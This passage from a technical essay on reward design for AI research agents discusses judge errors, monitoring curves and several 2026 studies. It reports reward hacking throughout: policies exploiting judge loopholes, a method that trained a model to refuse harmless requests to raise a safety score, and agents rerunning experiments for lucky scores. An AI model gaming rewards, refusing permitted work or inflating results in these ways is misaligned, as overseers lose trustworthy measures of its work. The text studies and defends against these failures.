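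2. Estimate the average reward of each family from a fixed set of past ideas.
3. Lower the rewards of ideas from families that usually score well, and raise those from families that usually score badly.
4. Leave the best idea from each family in the batch unchanged.

The last step protects a strong idea in a popular family. As written, it also denies the best idea in an unpopular family the bonus that the weaker ideas get. If the best idea scores 0.40, another scores 0.38 and the bonus is 0.05, the weaker idea ends up ahead with 0.43. Applying the exemption only when the correction would lower the score would avoid this.

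On a benchmark built from records of improvements to a small language model, Zou and colleagues measured how often at least one of eight ideas belonged to the right family of methods. The rate was 78% before reinforcement learning, 70% after GRPO and 91% with the remedy. These percentages appear to rest on only 23 cases, and an idea from the right family may still not work. Another test, in a commercial recommendation system, actually ran the ideas. The top-ranked idea succeeded about as often after the remedy (69%) as before it (68%), but the chance that at least one of the top three succeeded rose from 79% to 83%, a modest gain where one would expect variety to help.

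An agent's ideas can narrow even without training. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit a program and keep any edit that improves a score. Over 500 rounds, the edits continued to look varied on the surface, but the number of distinct kinds of edit fell by 50% to 70%. Raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, barely helped.

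Their own method, DAPS, gives more weight to rare kinds of edit and rejects those too similar to the last 200 it accepted. It also tests the program on separate data every ten rounds and returns to an earlier version if gains on that data have fallen too far behind. The table shows approximate gains in percentage points after 300 rounds, calculated from the reported averages. The random edits came from a fixed collection that the language model wrote in the first round.

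| Task | Ordinary agent, score it optimised | Ordinary agent, separate tests | Random edits, separate tests | DAPS, separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 11.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Prompt design | 9.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

On the separate tests, the ordinary agent did only slightly better than random edits. DAPS did much better, and it kept most of its advantage on further tests that no part of the system had used. Much of this came from the two components that promote variety. Without the periodic check, they raised the share of the gain that carried over to the separate tests from 44% to 71%. Adding the check raised it to 79%.

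### Lucky errors among the winners

The main objection to rewarding extreme results is that the highest score often comes from a lucky run or a faulty experiment. A bold policy may seem to produce exceptional ideas when its results are just noisier.

In the example with 100 ideas, the bold policy's best score was 0.80, about 0.50 above its mean. If only half of the variance in its scores reflects real differences, the expected true value of its top-scoring idea is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 0.55, which is below the safe policy's 0.63, assuming the safe policy's scores are accurate. The bold policy stays ahead only if at least about 65% of the variance in its scores is real.

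The 69.4% in Si and colleagues' search is open to this objection because it was the highest of about 500 scores, each of which was the highest accuracy during one training run. The gain over the baseline is too large for luck alone to explain, but luck could explain the lead over the best student solution, which scored 68.8%. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their best ideas would work at larger scale or on other datasets.

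Selection tends to inflate the scores of the winning ideas, so the usual remedy is to run them again. A designer can repeat each of the ten best of 100 ideas with a new random seed and rank them on the new results alone. Choosing the best of these ten repeats creates a smaller bias of the same kind, which one more run of the winner can reveal.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues did something similar for a second GPU program. They timed the best candidates ten times on each of three machines. A different candidate was fastest on each machine, and none beat the top human program by a statistically significant margin, though a single timing could easily have suggested otherwise.

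Repeating an experiment with a new seed won't reveal a leaked test set or a method that suits only one benchmark. Detecting these problems requires data that played no part in the selection, such as the further tests that He and colleagues kept out of the process entirely.

In training, the designer has to repeat an experiment before the update, or the policy will already have learned from the lucky result. This need not take much computation, because the highest-scoring outputs have the most influence under these objectives, and repeating the top eight of 128 experiments adds about 6% to the number of runs. The designer can then replace the first scores of those eight with the new ones, so that an idea that succeeded only by luck loses its high score.

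## Testing the reward before and during training

Several tests need only saved outputs and the scoring code, so it makes sense to run them before paying for a full training run. They can show, for example, whether a judge gives higher scores to confident prose.

### Pairs with a known order

The first test is to score pairs of papers whose correct ranking the designer already knows. Some pairs contain a sound but dull paper and an exciting one with a serious flaw. The designer can make the flawed paper by damaging a good one, for example by leaking test data into its training set, updating the results to match, and rewriting the introduction to make the work sound more important. Other pairs present the same idea in plain and in promotional language, and should receive equal scores.

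If the flawed paper wins, the component scores usually show why. A high correctness score means the judge missed the flaw, so the measure needs fixing. If the judge caught the flaw but novelty and impact outweighed it, the weight on correctness is too low or the reward needs a gate.

For the promotional pairs, the designer should compare the change in score with the normal spread within a group. Suppose promotional wording adds 0.08 to the impact score, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 within groups. Wording alone would move a paper by 0.8 standard deviations, enough to reorder many groups. The obvious fix is to rewrite every paper in neutral language before scoring.

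A good result on this test is only mildly reassuring. A reward that orders 30 out of 30 pairs correctly could still have an error rate of nearly 10%, and planted flaws are probably easier to spot than natural ones.

### Agreement with experts

Next, experts compare real outputs from the starting policy on novelty, correctness and impact separately. The judge needs to agree with the experts well above chance, but it is unlikely to agree with them much more often than they agree with one another. If the experts agree with one another on a component but not with the judge, the judge needs improving. If they disagree among themselves, a better judge may not help, and that component should get a lower coefficient.

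The direction of a judge's errors also matters, because a policy can exploit wrongful credit by producing more of whatever earns it. Two judges with the same overall agreement can therefore carry very different risks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared possible training judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on individual rubric criteria. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority 75.8% of the time, wrongly credited a criterion in 19.8% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 4.4%.

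### Changing the coefficients

After measuring the effective weights, the designer can raise and lower each coefficient by 20%, rescore the saved outputs and count how often the top choice changes. An example uses the four illustrative papers from the comparison of formulas, with scores for novelty, correctness and impact in that order: the safe tweak (0.25, 0.95, 0.30), the odd recombination (0.95, 0.25, 0.40), the fashionable claim (0.30, 0.40, 0.95) and the balanced result (0.50 for each). With equal coefficients, the fashionable claim ranks first, and the odd recombination also scores above the group average.

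| Change to one coefficient | Top paper | Papers that cross the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty +20% | Odd recombination | None |
| Novelty −20% | Fashionable claim | Odd recombination |
| Correctness +20% | Fashionable claim | Safe tweak, odd recombination |
| Correctness −20% | Fashionable claim | None |
| Impact +20% | Fashionable claim | None |
| Impact −20% | Odd recombination | None |

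The top paper changes in two of the six cases. In two others, it stays the same but at least one advantage changes sign, which matters for GRPO but not for a search.

If small changes to the coefficients reorder many groups, the designer should show experts the papers that changed places and ask which they prefer. If only a few groups change order, the designer's time is probably better spent on the judges than on further debate about the weights.

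### Predicting the first loophole

None of these tests shows which of a judge's weaknesses training will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that this depends on the policy as well as the judge. GRPO can reinforce a trick only if the policy tries it and the judge accepts it. They therefore give each trick an exposure, which is the number of rewards it can expect to collect in one training step:

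exposure = n × p × a

Here n is the number of responses per step, p is how often the starting policy uses the trick, and a is how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a language-model judge as the only reward and a hidden checker to detect wrong answers that the judge accepted. They studied 14 known patterns of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. The model produced these unprompted only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they planted the patterns in its fine-tuning data at different rates. They recorded the exposures before each run.

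In one run, the first of two planted patterns made up 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. With 256 responses per step, its exposure, or the expected number of accepted responses with the pattern per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The judge accepted the second pattern 90% of the time, but it made up only 0.59% of responses, so its exposure was 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, although the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

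The table shows how often each measure identified the pattern that the policy exploited first. The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 of the runs.

| Experiment | Runs with exploitation | Exposure | Judge's acceptance rate alone | Policy's frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked by a rule | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
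| Only two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The policy never exploited a judge on easy problems. Most honest answers to hard problems fail, so a trick that the judge accepts scores well above the rest of its group and gets an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Most research prompts are probably closer to the hard problems.

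Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later adopted a second pattern, which the judge always accepted more often than the first. Patching the first loophole may also delay exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of the runs, another took over after delays of 10 and 20 steps. The designer therefore has to repeat the audit after every repair.

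The designer could sample a few hundred outputs and look for known tricks. Suppose the policy renames an old method in 10% of outputs and the judge accepts 30% of these, while it invents data in 0.1% and the judge accepts 90%. With 256 outputs per step, the judge would accept an average of 7.7 outputs with renamed methods and 0.2 with invented data. The policy would probably learn renaming first. But invented data could become more common later because the judge accepts it more often, so it needs a gate too.

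This use of exposure is an extrapolation from one small model, problems with whole-number answers, and tricks that the researchers planted. A research agent may find tricks that nobody thought to look for, and a sample of a few hundred outputs will usually miss a trick that appears once in several thousand.

### Watching the curves

The total reward usually rises during training whether or not the research improves. Plotting each component separately is more informative, using scores from both the training judge and a held-out judge whose scores are not used as reward.

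In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini as the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Because Claude costs 20 times as much per token, it did only these occasional checks.

On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On the science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

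A constant difference in strictness between two judges can explain a gap of any size between their scores, but it can't explain why one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. Claude's own errors could have changed as the answers changed, but this seems an unlikely explanation because the later answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a more sensitive measure. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three held-out models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

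They also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the designer compares how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

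The designer should track variety by counting families of methods rather than comparing wording. In Yang and colleagues' study, the model's outputs were less random in the runs that declined most.

The table gives reasonable first responses to each pattern, though the designer should read some of the outputs before acting.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A component rises under the training judge and falls under the held-out judge | The policy is exploiting the judge | Stop, return to a checkpoint from before the split and fix the measure |
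| Novelty rises and correctness falls, and experts confirm both | The weights favour this trade | Raise the weight on correctness |
| Average correctness is steady, but a few outputs contain invented data | The average hides serious failures | Add a gate |
| The average reward rises while the methods become more alike | The policy is narrowing | Reward variety, and check whether the best outputs are still improving |
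| Held-out and expert scores stay level over several checks | The policy has learned what this reward can teach it | Stop |

Reweighting the criteria is a poor response when a model exploits the judge. Yang and colleagues tried giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, and the medical score late in training fell to 27.0%, compared with 28.2% in the unmodified run. Their own method ignores a random selection of criteria at each step, the same ones for every answer in the group, so that no single trick raises the reward every time. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the late scores from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in the unmodified run.

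A designer can also check whether the monitoring works. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that gives a judge known biases to study how training exploits them. Giving the judge a known bias in a short trial run would show how long the planned checks take to detect the exploitation.

### Errors that judges share

A held-out judge is useful only if it catches errors that the training judge misses. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of flawed papers. If their errors are independent, the held-out judge catches 80% of the flawed papers that the training judge accepted. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both judges accept 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%, of flawed papers. The held-out judge then catches only 40% of those that the training judge accepted.

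Some evidence suggests that language models make similar mistakes. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrongful credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same mix of causes for both. The judges credited answers that met only part of a requirement, merely implied the required content or discussed something related. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the study's figures may miss errors the panel shared, since it could detect errors only when the panel rejected the credit.

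Judges that use the same rubric also share its omissions. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred its answers for 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, and very little on errors it should avoid. At least one held-out check should therefore use different instructions as well as a different model.

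Experts are the best protection against shared errors, but their time is expensive. In Goel and colleagues' study, comparing two research plans took 45 minutes. At that pace, thirty comparisons would take 22.5 hours and cost about $3,400 at $150 an hour, which is what researchers earned for proposing ideas in another study. Repeating this at ten checkpoints would cost about $34,000, and reviewing full papers with code would take longer. Thirty comparisons would also detect only large differences, because experts would have to prefer the newer checkpoint in at least 21 of them to make chance an unlikely explanation.

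Experts who review only the outputs on which the judges disagree will never see the judges' shared errors, so part of the experts' sample should be drawn at random from outputs that both judges approved. If 10% of these are flawed, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one flawed output.

### After training: Anthropic's alignment researchers

The last tests check whether the agent's findings hold on other data, at a larger scale and under measures it never saw. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study by Anthropic fellows, applied all of these tests to a research reward. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train undesirable behaviours such as deception out of small open models. The agents' own weights never changed, so the study tests the reward as a guide for search, not for training.

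For each of ten behaviours, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one GPU and saw the resulting scores. On each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The reward was the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third received zero reward. A gate rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

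| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours |
| Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke the behaviour | The selected method beat the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length |
| A larger model | The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large (4.5 times for deception) |

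Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the methods they chose. They did not use the audit to select anything, which makes it the best evidence in the study.

Using several benchmarks mattered. When agents optimised a single benchmark for resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a document), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same behaviour, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

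The audit results could also help researchers decide when to stop. The audit scores behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the method near the middle had already achieved most of the real improvement, but Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of the two behaviours.

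Every method passed the gate, even though instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The gate was weak because it rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a test lay entirely below the untrained model's, and each test had only 200 to 300 questions. With 200 questions and 70% accuracy, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so a drop of less than about 13 points can pass. With 1,000 questions, the limit would be under 6 points.

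A gate also has to block the easiest way to cheat. In a larger experiment that scored ten safety problems together on a 32-billion-parameter model, the method with the highest score, 48.0, had trained the model to refuse harmless requests. A gate against excessive refusal rejected that method, so the best result was instead 21.6, from a method that passed every gate.

Two further runs tested a minimum novelty requirement. A method could go ahead only if a language model rated it above 60 out of 100 for how much it would surprise a researcher. On the agents' benchmarks, the winning methods scored as well as or better than those from ordinary runs, so the requirement looked harmless in both cases. In the audit, however, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where it barely improved on the untrained model.

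A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the final audits. It comes from the same model family as the agents, so it may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also point out that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the methods may have harmed unmeasured abilities. They did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning, and warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research, where no benchmark can show whether a method worked.
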